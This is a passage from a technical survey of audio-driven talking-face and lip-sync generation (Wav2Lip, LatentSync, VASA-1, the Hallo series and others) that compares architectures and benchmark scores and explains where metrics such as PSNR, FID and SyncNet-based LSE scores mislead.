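Longer windows help, probably because movement shows timing better than a single mouth shape, but freezing the network matters more. A frozen network with one frame is more accurate than a fine-tuned network with five, and it trains a better generator. With fine-tuning, going from one frame to five hardly improves the videos.

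Prajwal and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy after fine-tuning to visual flaws in the generated faces. Early in training, these faces have obvious flaws, such as smears and badly joined edges, so a network trained to reject them can rely on the flaws and make little use of the sound. It then tends to accept real video with the wrong soundtrack, because real faces have no such flaws. The generator in turn learns to remove flaws but gets little correction for bad timing. The ablation shows that fine-tuning lowers accuracy, but it does not directly test whether visual flaws are the cause.

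LipGAN's discriminator trained on real frames paired with the wrong audio, which should have discouraged this shortcut. Its poor accuracy suggests that such pairs are not always enough, although seeing only one frame also limited its accuracy.

The LSE-D column warrants some caution because SyncNet, which computes it, is closely related to the sync expert, although Chung and Zisserman trained SyncNet on different data. Wav2Lip even scores better than real LRS2 video.

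### The separate discriminator for image quality

Prajwal and colleagues call the sync expert a discriminator, but it is not adversarial, because it never trains against the generator. Wav2Lip trained with only the sync expert and the L1 loss is therefore not a GAN. This version syncs the lips accurately but sometimes slightly blurs the redrawn area.

A second version adds an ordinary GAN discriminator, which receives real and generated faces without the sound and keeps training throughout so that it learns to spot visual flaws. This discriminator improves the picture but makes lip-sync slightly worse. On LRS2, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, improved from 4.89 to 4.45 (lower is better), while LSE-D worsened from 6.39 to 6.47. Lip-sync worsened more on LRS3, a dataset of TED talks, where LSE-D rose from 6.65 to 6.99.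 Prajwal and colleagues released both versions so that users could choose.

### What 14 viewers preferred

Prajwal and colleagues also asked 14 people to compare versions of videos from YouTube. Each video had a dubbed soundtrack, unrelated speech, or translated speech from a text-to-speech program. For each one, the viewers chose the version they found most appealing to watch.

| Soundtrack | Original mouth | Speech2Vid | LipGAN | Wav2Lip | Wav2Lip with image discriminator |
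|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubbed | 3.15% | 0% | 2.35% | 34.3% | 60.2% |
| Unrelated speech | 3.24% | 0% | 3.16% | 29.1% | 64.5% |
| Text-to-speech | 8.32% | 0% | 1.64% | 41.2% | 51.2% |

The two Wav2Lip versions together won more than 90% of the votes in every group. The text-to-speech row adds up to 102.4%, so at least one of its figures is wrong, but the error is too small to affect the result. The version with the image discriminator came first in every group, although viewers rated its lip-sync slightly lower. For videos with unrelated speech, it scored 4.18 out of 5 for sync and 4.05 for visual quality, compared with 4.24 and 3.68 for the version without the discriminator.

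Prajwal and colleagues also conclude that viewers liked LipGAN's output less than the original, unsynchronised videos. The votes are weak evidence for this, because each viewer picked only a favourite and hardly anyone picked LipGAN's output or the original videos. LipGAN's output scored higher than the original videos for overall experience in two of the three groups.

The test measured viewers' preferences, not whether they could tell that a video was fake. Real, untranslated videos scored 4.83 for sync and 4.91 for visual quality, well above either version of Wav2Lip.

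### Small changes to Wav2Lip

Wang and colleagues designed AttnWav2Lip to make the generator itself focus on the mouth. It adds attention modules to the face encoder and decoder. One module learns which parts of the image to weight more heavily, and another does the same for the network's internal features. The spatial maps that Wang and colleagues plotted were brightest around the lips.

LSE-D improved slightly on LRS2, the training dataset, from 7.52 with the retrained Wav2Lip to 7.34, but worsened on LRS3, from 8.84 to 8.93.

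*LPIPS-AttnWav2Lip* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023; reposted 2026) keeps the attention modules and sync loss of its GAN-based predecessor but replaces the image discriminator with LPIPS, so it is no longer a GAN. LPIPS is a loss that passes the generated and real images through a pretrained image-recognition network and compares the resulting features. It penalises blur more than a pixel loss does, and it avoids the instability of training two networks against each other.

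Chen and colleagues also changed how audio and face features are combined. Wav2Lip joins the two together, and they argue that the sound's influence then fades in the later layers. Their system instead rescales the face features nine times so that their mean and spread match those of the audio features. LSE-D on LRS2 was 6.83, compared with 7.17 for AttnWav2Lip. Removing either the new loss or the rescaling reduced the gain. In a survey of 32 people, the new system scored 3.77 out of 5 for lip-sync, compared with 2.20 for Wav2Lip with its image discriminator, but it scored lower on visual quality, at 3.33 to 3.78. Participants complained about the low resolution, which was still 96 by 96 pixels.

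These improvements are smaller than the differences between published scores for the baseline, Wav2Lip without its image discriminator. Its LSE-D on LRS2 is 6.39 in the original paper and 7.15 in Chen and colleagues' tests, while Wang and colleagues got 7.52 for their retrained model. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the baseline scores slightly better than AttnWav2Lip, which was designed to improve on it.

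### LatentSync: the same idea in a diffusion model

In *LatentSync*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the generator with a latent diffusion model, which removes noise from a compressed version of the image. They expected methods from diffusion-based portrait animation to transfer to lip-sync editing, but the lips matched the sound poorly because the model was given a masked frame. Muscles in the cheeks and around the eyes move with the mouth, so during training the model could predict much of the missing mouth from the visible face and make little use of the sound. Portrait animation has no masked frame to provide these clues.

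To test this explanation, Li and colleagues trained the model with four mask sizes. Without a sync loss, SyncNet's confidence score rose from 2.5 with the smallest mask to 6.7 with the largest, since a larger mask hides more of the clues. With a sync loss, the score was between 8.3 and 9.1 for every mask. The final system uses a sync loss and a mask that covers the entire face. The mask stays in a fixed position because one that followed the jaw would reveal how the mouth moves.

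Adding the sync loss is harder in a diffusion model, because SyncNet needs clear pictures and the model trains on noisy, compressed ones. LatentSync first estimates the clean compressed image in a single step:

$$\hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t)}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

Here *z<sub>t</sub>* is the noisy compressed image, ε<sub>θ</sub> is the model's prediction of the noise in it, and ᾱ<sub>t</sub> sets how much of the original signal remains. A decoder turns the estimate back into pixels, and a frozen SyncNet scores 16 decoded frames against the sound. Decoding uses a lot of memory, so the model first learns to fill in faces without the sync loss, and a second stage of training adds it.

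Li and colleagues also tried a SyncNet that works directly on compressed images, which avoids the decoding step. It raised sync confidence from 4.6 to 7.9, but the version that works on pixels reached 8.9, probably because compression discards some detail around the lips.

The SyncNet was hard to train. Its loss often stuck at 0.69, or −log(0.5), which is the loss of a network that has learned nothing and gives every pair a probability of one half. Larger batches, 16 frames instead of five, and correcting timing errors in the training videos all helped. The resulting StableSyncNet reached 94% accuracy on HDTF, a set of high-definition talking-face videos, compared with 91% for the best earlier network.

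### Where the method stands in 2026

A frozen SyncNet remains common in lip-sync training, even as newer systems drop other parts of Wav2Lip. *From Inpainting to Editing* (2025) describes a diffusion system that edits the whole face without a mask but still has a SyncNet loss. *Lip Forcing* (2026) uses SyncNet as a reward in training a fast diffusion model. *HighSync* (2026), however, lists reliance on SyncNet among LatentSync's weaknesses.

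*LiveSync* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses GANs, combining a frozen SyncNet with two adversarial networks, one for the lower face and one for the lips. It also addresses a weakness that goes back to LipGAN. In training, the reference frame comes from another moment and often shows a different pose, but in editing it is the current frame. LiveSync therefore takes a real frame and uses its own generator to give it a different mouth, driven by unrelated speech. With this altered frame as the reference, the pose matches but the correct mouth isn't there to copy, so the generator learns to restore it from the original sound.

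Training on these altered frames improved LiveSync's FID on HDTF from 28.5 to 16.6 and its sync confidence from 8.94 to 9.14. Luo and colleagues compared the system with nine others, including the two below.

| System | Sync confidence | FID | Processing time relative to Wav2Lip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Lip | 8.42 | 31.7 | 1 |
| LatentSync | 6.81 | 8.0 | 265 |
| LiveSync | 9.14 | 16.6 | 3.1 |

LatentSync has by far the best images of the three but is far slower. Six years after its release, Wav2Lip still had the highest sync confidence of the nine older systems on these videos. Li and colleagues had found LatentSync ahead of Wav2Lip on HDTF, 8.9 to 8.2, so the ranking depends on who runs the test.

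A high SyncNet score does not guarantee the right mouth shapes. *PVSync* (Stephen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows a generated clip in which the mouth moves in time with the speech but the lips never close for the *p* in "play". Stephen and colleagues first trained a network only to match half-second windows of video and sound, then tested whether it could tell correct mouth shapes from wrong ones. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random correct pair above a random wrong one, was 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. Further training that grouped sounds by viseme raised this to 0.91 in the final version. They use the network to score finished videos and have not trained a generator against it.

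## Head movement, expression and the move to diffusion models

A lip-sync editor keeps the head movements of the video it edits. A portrait animation system starts with only a photograph, so it must generate every nod, glance and raised eyebrow, and the speech does not determine most of these. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2020) observe in *MakeItTalk* that two people can say the same words with very different head movements and expressions. A network therefore has to choose among many acceptable movements.

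Some systems avoid choosing a head movement by copying one from another video. Others predict a single movement for each recording, or sample one at random from the range that would suit it. Diffusion models are good at this kind of sampling, which helps explain why they have largely replaced GANs in portrait animation.

### Landmarks: MakeItTalk

MakeItTalk animates a photograph to match a voice recording. A voice-conversion network first splits the recording into two codes, one for what the person says and one for whose voice it is. The first code controls the lips and jaw. Both codes control the head movement and the rest of the expression, because Zhou and colleagues expected each speaker to have a characteristic way of moving.

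One part of the system moves the lips, using 0.3-second windows of sound because a phoneme lasts a few hundredths of a second. A swing of the head can take several seconds, so a separate part moves the head using four-second windows. Each part calculates how far to shift 68 three-dimensional landmarks.

Zhou and colleagues applied adversarial training to the movement instead of the picture. Their discriminator receives a sequence of landmarks with the speech and voice codes, and scores how real the motion looks. A separate image network, trained without a discriminator, makes the video. The program draws the landmarks as coloured lines and stacks the drawing with the photograph, and the network converts each pair into a 256-by-256-pixel frame, at about 22 frames a second.

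To test the voice code, the researchers compared generated head rotation with the real recording. The error was 8.0 degrees with the speaker's own code and 28.7 degrees with another speaker's. Copying the movement from a different video of the same person gave an error of 10.3 degrees. The voice code carries information about how a person moves, but all 67 test speakers were also in the training data, so the result may not hold for new speakers.

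MakeItTalk always produces the same movement for a given photograph and recording, and later measurements suggest that its head movement is only weakly related to the speech. For *VASA-1*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to compare head movement with sound, much as SyncNet compares lips with sound. On one-minute clips, mostly of lectures and coaching sessions, MakeItTalk scored 0.002, compared with 0.559 for real video.

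The image network also redraws the background with the head, so the room seems to move. Large head movements distort the face and expose parts of the neck and hair that the photograph does not show. The lips often fail to match the sounds *b*, *m*, *p*, *f* and *v*. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the voice-conversion network, which tends to lose very short sounds.

### Separate codes and 3D faces: PC-AVS and SadTalker

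PC-AVS, from 2021, represents a face with separate codes for identity, head pose and speech content, which a generator combines into a picture. The identity code comes from a photograph, the speech code from the recording, and the pose code from a second video that the user supplies. The user can therefore control the head, but its movements still don't match the speech, because the person in the second video was saying something else. The codes are also hard to separate. Xu and colleagues, who built a similar set of codes for VASA-1, note that a skewed mouth may coincide with a tilted head, so a network can easily confuse expression with pose.

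SadTalker (2023) uses a 3D face model in which a short list of numbers, called coefficients, sets the expression and head position. In *Exploiting Temporal Audio-Visual Correlation Embedding for Audio-Driven One-Shot Talking Head Animation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reuse SadTalker's audio stage and describe how it works. One network converts a mel spectrogram and a reference expression into expression coefficients for each frame. A variational autoencoder, a type of network that can turn random numbers into varied outputs, produces the head pose. A renderer then animates the photograph to match the coefficients.

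SadTalker predicts lip movement directly but samples head movement, because speech determines the lips more closely than the head. Its head movements are small, however. On the one-minute clips from the VASA-1 tests, the average change in head angle from frame to frame was 0.252, compared with 0.405 in real video. In *KeyFace*, Bigata, Stypułkowski and colleagues (2025) also found SadTalker's videos relatively static and its movements repetitive.

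### A path through StyleGAN's faces

StyleGAN is a GAN that generates sharp portraits of people who do not exist. Each portrait corresponds to a point in the network's internal space, and nearby points give similar faces. *Talking Head from Speech Audio using a Pre-trained Image Generator* (Alghamdi, Bulpitt and colleagues, 2022) treats a video as a path through this space. An existing encoder finds the point *w* for a photograph, a recurrent network converts the speech into a displacement *d* for each frame, and StyleGAN draws the face at *w* + *d*. The frames measure 1024 by 1024 pixels, whereas most earlier systems that worked on any face produced small or tightly cropped pictures.

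StyleGAN was trained on still photographs of people who were mostly posing, so its talking faces were somewhat distorted. Alghamdi and colleagues corrected this by tuning the generator on the person in the photograph, which takes less than two minutes for a single picture. Tuning on a five-second video instead improved the mouths. After tuning, the system's FID on GRID was 5.3, compared with 11.1 for Wav2Lip and 13.6 for the three-discriminator GAN (lower is better). Its lip landmarks were about as accurate as Wav2Lip's.

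Better pictures did not solve the problem of choosing which movement to generate. The network has no random input and is trained to minimise the distance between its predicted path and the real one, so movement that cannot be predicted from the speech tends to average out. The two test datasets, GRID and TCD-TIMIT, consist of people reading sentences to a camera, so they provide little information about head movement.

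### How diffusion models avoid the average

A speaker might be equally likely to turn 10 degrees left or right on a particular word. A network that receives only the speech and is trained to minimize squared error does best by predicting no turn, so the head never turns.

Diffusion models also train on squared error, but they receive an additional input. The loss in VASA-1 is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert X^0 - H(X^t,\, t,\, C)\big\rVert^2$$

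where *X*<sup>0</sup> is a real sequence of movements, *X<sup>t</sup>* is the same sequence with noise added, *t* is the noise level, and *C* contains the speech and any other controls. The network *H* estimates the real movement from the noisy version and the speech together.

For example, suppose the noisy value is half the real turn plus half a random number with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. If this value is 3 degrees to the right, a right turn is 77% likely, and the estimate with the lowest squared error is 5.4 degrees to the right instead of zero.

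To generate a movement, the program starts from pure noise, and its best estimate of the movement is at first close to zero. Each step removes some of the noise and moves the value towards the current estimate, so a slight lean to one side grows into a full turn. Different starting noise can produce the opposite turn. Over many runs, the head turns left and right about equally often, as the real speaker does.

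A GAN can also turn noise into varied movement, as the three-discriminator system did with blinks. But GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output. Bigata and colleagues, including all three creators of that system, give mode collapse as a reason for the move to diffusion.

### VASA-1: generating movement instead of pixels

Running a diffusion model on every pixel of a video is slow. VASA-1, from Microsoft Research Asia, uses diffusion only to generate a compact description of the movement, and a separate decoder draws the frames.

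An encoder splits each training frame into a 3D representation of appearance, an identity code, a head pose, and one code for all facial movement, including the lips, eyes and eyebrows. To keep pose and facial movement separate, Xu and colleagues take two frames of the same person. They put the first frame's pose on the second frame, and the second frame's facial movement on the first. Both results should show the same pose and expression, so training penalises any difference between them.

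The diffusion model then learns to generate the pose and facial-movement codes from speech. Users can also set the direction of gaze, the distance from the camera and, to a limited extent, the emotion. For each new window of speech, the model starts from the last few frames of movement in the previous window, which keeps the motion continuous.

This model has about 29 million parameters, compared with 200 million in the network that encodes and draws faces. VASA-1 produces 512-by-512 video at up to 40 frames a second on one desktop graphics card, an RTX 4090, with a starting delay of 170 milliseconds.

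During generation, VASA-1 uses a technique called guidance to strengthen the influence of the speech. For speech alone, the calculation is

$$\hat{X} = (1+\lambda)\,H(\text{with speech}) - \lambda\,H(\text{without speech})$$

The program runs the network with and without the speech and exaggerates the difference between the two results. λ is normally 0.5. The table gives results on the one-minute clips. FVD, the Fréchet video distance, extends FID to short pieces of video, and a lower score is better.

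| System | Sync confidence | Match between head and speech | Amount of head movement | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MakeItTalk | −0.12 | 0.002 | 0.190 | 304.8 |
| SadTalker | 5.50 | 0.383 | 0.252 | 214.5 |
| VASA-1 | 7.96 | 0.465 | 0.316 | 105.9 |
| VASA-1 without speech guidance | 7.13 | 0.421 | 0.290 | 116.5 |
| VASA-1 with 10 steps instead of 50 | 8.29 | 0.523 | 0.243 | 117.1 |
| VASA-1 trained on 10% of the data | 7.99 | 0.441 | 0.229 | 147.4 |
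| Real video | 7.19 | 0.559 | 0.405 | 29.2 |

VASA-1 has higher sync confidence than real video because it uses guidance. Without guidance, the two scores are nearly equal. Raising the guidance scale λ to 2 increases VASA-1's score further, but the mouth then moves too much on loud sounds and the head jitters during fast speech.

Cutting the number of steps from 50 to 10 makes the movement model about five times faster and improves its match with the speech, but the head moves less. Training on a tenth of the data similarly reduces head movement and hardly changes the lip-sync, so more data seems to help mainly by adding variety. Even the full system moves the head less than real speakers do.

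VASA-1 draws people only down to the torso and does not model how hair or clothing moves separately. Skin texture can also appear to stick in place as the face moves. Xu and colleagues ran all of these comparisons themselves, but SadTalker trails VASA-1 by a wide margin even when VASA-1 uses a tenth of its training data.

### Flow matching, and one model for several tasks

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *FacEDiT*, also generate movement separately from the picture, using flow matching. This method mixes noise *F*<sub>0</sub> and real movement *F*<sub>1</sub> in a straight line:

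$$F_t = (1-t)\,F_0 + t\,F_1$$

The network learns to predict *F*<sub>1</sub> − *F*<sub>0</sub>, the direction from the noise to the movement. To generate a new movement, the program starts from noise and follows the predicted direction in steps as *t* rises from 0 to 1.

FacEDiT describes each frame's movement with 75 numbers for expression, head rotation and position. During training, Kim and colleagues hide some of these numbers, and the network fills them in from the speech and the movement that remains visible. What is hidden determines the task. Hiding all movement after the opening frames gives portrait animation, and hiding only the lip numbers gives lip-sync editing. Hiding a short stretch in the middle of a video lets an editor replace a misspoken phrase, even if the new phrase is longer. The program generates matching movement for the gap and joins it to the original footage.

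### Why long videos drift

Most diffusion systems generate a short piece of video at a time and use its last frames to start the next, so a small flaw in one piece can carry over and grow. The original Hallo, a 2024 portrait animation system from a group led by Fudan University, has this problem, and its successor addresses it.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2024) designed *Hallo2* to take movement from the earlier frames and appearance from the original photograph. During training, they deleted a random quarter of the small patches in each earlier frame and added noise to the rest. This left enough information to show how the face was moving, but the model had to get the fine detail from the photograph.

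Hallo2 tested the change on four-minute videos made from CelebV, a dataset of celebrity faces. FID fell from 82.7 to 37.9, and FVD from 1,088 to 477. Deleting patches produced nearly all of the improvement, since noise alone lowered FID only to 78.3. The abstract describes the method as the first to generate hour-long portrait animations, but the measured comparisons stop at four minutes and use looped speech.

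Hallo2 generates 512-by-512 frames, and a second network can enlarge them to 4096 by 4096. Cui and colleagues measured quality without this enlargement, so the scores do not apply to the 4K output. They also note heavy computing demands at 4K, artefacts from the deleted patches, and a limited range of poses and expressions from a single photograph.

To limit drift, KeyFace uses one diffusion model to generate widely spaced frames covering several seconds and another to fill the gaps between them. The frames within a segment therefore do not depend on a long chain of earlier ones. In tests by Bigata and colleagues, KeyFace's image quality stayed steady over time, while Hallo's declined.

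KeyFace can also change a person's emotion gradually during a video, and it generates faces that laugh, sigh or cough. Software that classified nine types of vocal sound from the generated faces alone was right 42% of the time. When KeyFace lacked an audio encoder trained on sounds other than speech, accuracy fell to 10%, about the level of guessing.

### Building on general video models

Hallo2 and VASA-1 work best with a fairly conventional portrait. If the person is holding a microphone, or people are walking past in the background, the system also has to animate things unrelated to the face. General video models have learned how such things move because they were trained on much broader footage.

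Cui, Li and colleagues (2024) built *Hallo3* by adapting CogVideoX, a diffusion model that generates video from text. They first trained it to keep a person's identity, using a copy of the network to extract details from a photograph. They then froze those parts and added layers that respond to speech. Hallo3 takes a photograph, a recording and a text description, and generates 49 frames of 480 by 720 pixels at a time. It starts each new set of frames from the last two frames of the previous set.

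The researchers filtered Hallo3's training footage, which included YouTube videos and films, from more than 3,500 hours down to about 134. It contained much more head and body movement than most talking-face datasets, which made lip sync worse on frontal faces. On the frontal faces of HDTF, Hallo3's sync confidence was 7.25, compared with 7.75 for the original Hallo and 7.89 for SadTalker. On 34 harder pictures, with unusual angles, accessories and moving backgrounds, Hallo3 scored 6.15 and Hallo 4.65. Hallo3 also produced about two and a half times as much movement of the person. Cui and colleagues chose the harder pictures themselves, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

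*TalkingHeadBench* (2025), a set of videos for testing detection software, includes videos made with Hallo3. The paper rates their quality as generally high and any visual faults as less pronounced or systematic than those of some open academic models. The next system in the series, *Hallo4* (2025), adds direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one marked as better than the other.

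OmniAvatar, another 2025 system built on a general video model, shows a similar trade-off between the head and the mouth. In *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation*, Quignon, Chopin and colleagues (2025) scored systems by how closely they matched real video, with 1 as a perfect match. OmniAvatar scored 0.60 for head movement, compared with 0.24 for Hallo2, 0.28 for SadTalker and 0.11 for Wav2Lip. But it scored only 0.62 for lip steadiness during silence, where Hallo2 scored 0.96. Hallo2's low score for head movement also shows that diffusion does not guarantee lively head movement.

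### What GANs still do

GANs no longer set the standard for quality in portrait animation. VASA-1 has about half SadTalker's FVD on one-minute clips, and Hallo2 beats SadTalker on FID and FVD for four-minute clips. Bigata and colleagues asked 51 people to choose the more realistic of two five-second videos. The resulting ratings imply that viewers would prefer KeyFace to SadTalker about 68% of the time on HDTF and 70% on CelebV-Text, a more varied dataset of faces.

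The advantage depends on the system and the length of the video. Viewers in the same study rated AniPortrait, a diffusion system, below SadTalker on both datasets. In Cui and colleagues' four-minute tests on HDTF, SadTalker had a better FVD than all three older diffusion systems, including the original Hallo. Its sync confidence (7.40) was nearly the same as Hallo2's (7.38). Diffusion has brought clearer gains in image quality and natural movement than in lip-sync.

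Some diffusion-based systems still use adversarial training, mostly in the parts that draw the picture. Hallo2's enlargement network builds on VQGAN, an image model trained partly with a discriminator. FacEDiT generates movement by flow matching but draws its frames with LivePortrait, which Cui and colleagues describe as using GAN technology. LivePortrait came first among the 17 systems in the THEval ranking, though it had the easier task of copying a real person's filmed movements. A GAN-based renderer can therefore produce excellent video if it receives good movement, and diffusion has helped most with generating that movement from speech.

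Speed is the other reason to use a GAN, because the generator produces a frame in a single pass. This is why the lip-sync editor LiveSync is much faster than the diffusion-based LatentSync.

### Generating the voice and the face together

All of these systems need a finished recording of the speech, but newer video generators can produce the sound as well. *Hallo-Live* (2026) describes a system that takes a written prompt and generates a speaking person's voice and video together. The system can make photorealistic portraits, stylised characters and scenes with several speakers.

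Hallo-Live is a faster version of Ovi, a larger model that also generates sound and video together. Its developers used distillation, in which a fast model learns to match the output of a slower one, and guided the training with measures of what people prefer. Hallo-Live runs at 20.4 frames a second with a delay of 0.94 seconds. That is 16 times Ovi's frame rate and about a hundredth of its delay, which implies that Ovi produces just over one frame a second and takes about a minute and a half to respond.

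That speed requires two H200 data-centre graphics cards and is still slightly below the usual 25 frames a second. The developers list cheaper hardware, longer conversations and better control of the body and camera as future work.

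## How quality is measured, and where the measures mislead

Human ratings are slow to collect, so researchers mostly compare talking-face systems with automatic scores. Each score covers one property, such as sharpness or lip-sync, and a video can score well on it and still look wrong. Another problem is that several systems now get better results on the standard lip-sync scores than real recordings of people speaking do.

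### Comparing pixels with a real recording

The simplest test is to generate a video from a real clip's soundtrack and compare the result with the real frames. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, does this pixel by pixel:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MSE is the average squared difference in brightness, and 255 is the highest brightness a pixel can have. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels, and an increase of 10 decibels means the squared error is a tenth as large.

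A natural blink can sharply lower a generated frame's peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). Suppose a generated frame of 10,000 pixels is off by 5 brightness levels everywhere. Its mean squared error (MSE) is 25 and its PSNR is 34.2 dB. If the generated face is blinking and the real one is not, 200 pixels around the eyes might be off by 140 instead. The MSE then rises to 0.98 × 25 + 0.02 × 140² = 416.5, and the PSNR falls to 21.9 dB. A blurrier frame with open eyes, off by 10 everywhere, scores 28.1 dB, well above the sharper frame with the blink. PSNR also falls when the real speaker blinks and the generated face does not, so a blink that comes half a second late lowers the score twice.

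SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small patches instead of single pixels. It multiplies three terms, for brightness, contrast and structure. The brightness term is

$$l = \frac{2ab + c}{a^2 + b^2 + c}$$

where *a* and *b* are the average brightness of the real and generated patches, and *c* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The term equals 1 when the averages match. SSIM still needs the two pictures to line up, so a head that has drifted a few pixels sideways scores badly even if every detail is right.

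PSNR seems to be a poor guide to which videos viewers prefer. In *Beyond Lip Sync*, Tang (2026) asked 19 people to compare videos from eight lip-sync systems and choose the best on four criteria, including realism and lip-sync. Tang compared the votes with the automatic scores using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are opposite and near 0 when they are unrelated. For PSNR, the correlation was between −0.10 and 0.02 on all four criteria. For DISTS, which compares structure and texture in the features of a pretrained network, it was about 0.8. Eight systems is a small sample, but LatentSync, which had the best PSNR, received few votes.

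### Sharpness, realism and identity

CPBD (cumulative probability of blur detection) estimates sharpness from the edges in a picture. It needs no real recording for comparison, so it does not penalise blinks. It also does not measure whether a sharp mouth has the right shape. In the GRID ablation, the version whose lips were hardest to read also had the sharpest generated frames.

FID compares whole collections of images. A pretrained image-recognition network turns each frame into a list of features. The calculation then treats the real and generated features as two bell-shaped clouds and compares their centres and spreads:

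$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here μ is the average feature list for the real (*r*) or generated (*g*) frames, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real frames average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, FID is 1 + 1 = 2. A generator that produces the same good face every time scores poorly because its spread is too small.

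FID doesn't account for frame order or sound, so shuffling a video's frames leaves the score unchanged. On LRS2, Prajwal and colleagues measured an FID of 4.86 for LipGAN and 4.89 for Wav2Lip without its image discriminator, although LipGAN's lip movements matched the speech far less accurately. Small samples also distort FID, and studies of talking faces often use only a few hundred videos.

FVD uses the same formula as FID, but its features come from I3D, a network that processes short pieces of video, so it can register jerky movement. Quignon and colleagues caution that it still depends more on the quality of single frames than on how the frames follow one another. Neither measure uses the sound.

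To check identity, researchers run face-recognition software on the photograph and on each generated frame, then measure how far apart the results are. Vougioukas and colleagues found an average distance of 0.000098 between real images of the same person and 0.0014 between different people. Their GAN scored 0.000147, much closer to the same-person figure. Other papers report cosine similarity, where higher is better. A photograph that never moves would get a perfect score on either measure. Both are also weak for lip-sync editing, because most of the face comes unchanged from the source video. Tang points out that skin and face shape dominate these scores, so a system can replace a person's teeth with generic ones with little effect on its score.

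### Landmarks, lip-reading and blinks

Landmark distance (LMD), the measure used in the ATVGnet tests, can be calculated for the whole face or only the mouth. The whole-face version penalises any head movement that differs from the recording, even if it is natural, while the mouth version penalises delays too short for viewers to notice. Prajwal and colleagues also found that landmark software can place lip points quite inaccurately on generated faces.

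Lip-reading programs are used to test whether the mouth forms the right words. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. This is closer to what viewers care about, but a video that runs half a second behind the audio could still be perfectly readable. The result also depends on the program used. Vougioukas and colleagues could use LipNet only on the GRID dataset, where the six-word phrases follow a fixed pattern that may make the words easier to predict.

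Blink detectors use the eye aspect ratio, which compares the height of the eye opening with its width:

$$\text{EAR} = \frac{\lVert p_2-p_6\rVert + \lVert p_3-p_5\rVert}{\lVert p_1-p_4\rVert}$$

Points *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>4</sub> are the corners of the eye, and the other four form two pairs on the upper and lower lids. For an eye 30 pixels wide and 10 pixels open at both pairs, the ratio is (10 + 10)/30, or 0.67. When the lids are 2 pixels apart, it is 0.13. Dividing by the width keeps the ratio from depending on the size of the face. The program counts each sharp drop as a blink and takes the peaks on either side as its start and end. In hand-labelled videos, the start was off by 1.4 frames on average and the end by 2.1.

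Blink rate is a fairer measure than PSNR because it does not require each blink to match one in the recording. But a face that blinked at unnaturally regular intervals could still match the human average exactly.

### What LSE-D and LSE-C measure

Both lip-sync error scores come from SyncNet's search for the best timing offset. LSE-D is the smallest distance at any offset, and LSE-C, the confidence score, is the median distance across offsets minus that smallest distance. For real LRS2 video, LSE-D averages 6.74 and LSE-C 7.84, so the median distance averages about 14.6.

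A constant delay hardly affects either LSE score. When Bigata and colleagues shifted real videos against their sound, both scores stayed flat up to about 400 milliseconds, a delay viewers would easily notice. They treat this as a fault in SyncNet. The likely cause is that SyncNet searches a range of offsets for the best match. Quignon and colleagues describe a range of 10 frames in each direction, or 400 milliseconds at 25 frames a second. A study that reports LSE should therefore also report the offset. In tests by Vougioukas and colleagues, the frame-by-frame GAN was eight frames out of sync on TCD-TIMIT.

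The lip-sync scores LSE-D and LSE-C also change for reasons unrelated to the lips. When Quignon and colleagues re-encoded the audio of the HDTF videos in a different format, the scores changed by 0.4 on average, and by up to 1.2 for some videos. Changing the video format had a similar effect, and people noticed no difference in either case. Bigata and colleagues found that moving the picture sideways by 75 pixels or rotating it by 20 degrees changed the scores substantially.

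### How Wav2Lip changed the test

Before Wav2Lip, researchers tested lip-sync editors on a video's own soundtrack so they had real frames for comparison. To stop the system from copying the correct mouth, they gave it a random frame from elsewhere in the video as its reference.

Prajwal and colleagues objected that a random reference frame forces the system to change the head pose, which actual editing does not require. Different papers also drew different random frames, so their results were not comparable. Because the reference changed at every step, the test could not measure whether the output was steady over time.

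To solve this, they changed the sound instead of the reference frame, pairing each test video with speech from another video. The system can then receive the current frame without that frame showing the correct lip shape. They published the list of pairs so that everyone could run the same test. It contains 14,000 pairs each from LRS2 and LRS3, and 28,000 from LRW.

When a talking face is generated from new speech, no real video exists of the person saying those words, so PSNR, SSIM and landmark distance have nothing to compare the output with. Prajwal and colleagues introduced LSE-D and LSE-C to fill this gap, but both are computed with SyncNet, so the whole lip-sync result depends on that model.

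"A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need for Speech to Lip Generation In ..." introduced ReSyncED, the collection of YouTube videos that its 14 viewers judged. The dataset mainly added a way to test automatic scores and human opinion on the same ordinary footage.

Tests on a video's own soundtrack remain common, and some again let the system see the mouth it has to reproduce. Tang notes that the released code for Wav2Lip, LatentSync and another editor, MuseTalk, uses the unmasked current frame as the reference. When Tang supplied a frame from a different recording of the same person, LatentSync's LPIPS error around the mouth rose from 0.262 to 0.334 on studio recordings and from 0.191 to 0.280 on HDTF. Some of the quality in published comparisons therefore comes from copying the reference frame.

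### When a generated video beats a real one

The table compares real video with video from Wav2Lip without its image discriminator. Lower LSE-D and higher LSE-C scores are better. The last row compares the ReSyncED videos that have synthetic speech with real, untranslated videos.

| Test set | LSE-D, Wav2Lip | LSE-D, real | LSE-C, Wav2Lip | LSE-C, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRW | 6.512 | 7.012 | 7.490 | 6.931 |
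| LRS2 | 6.386 | 6.736 | 7.789 | 7.838 |
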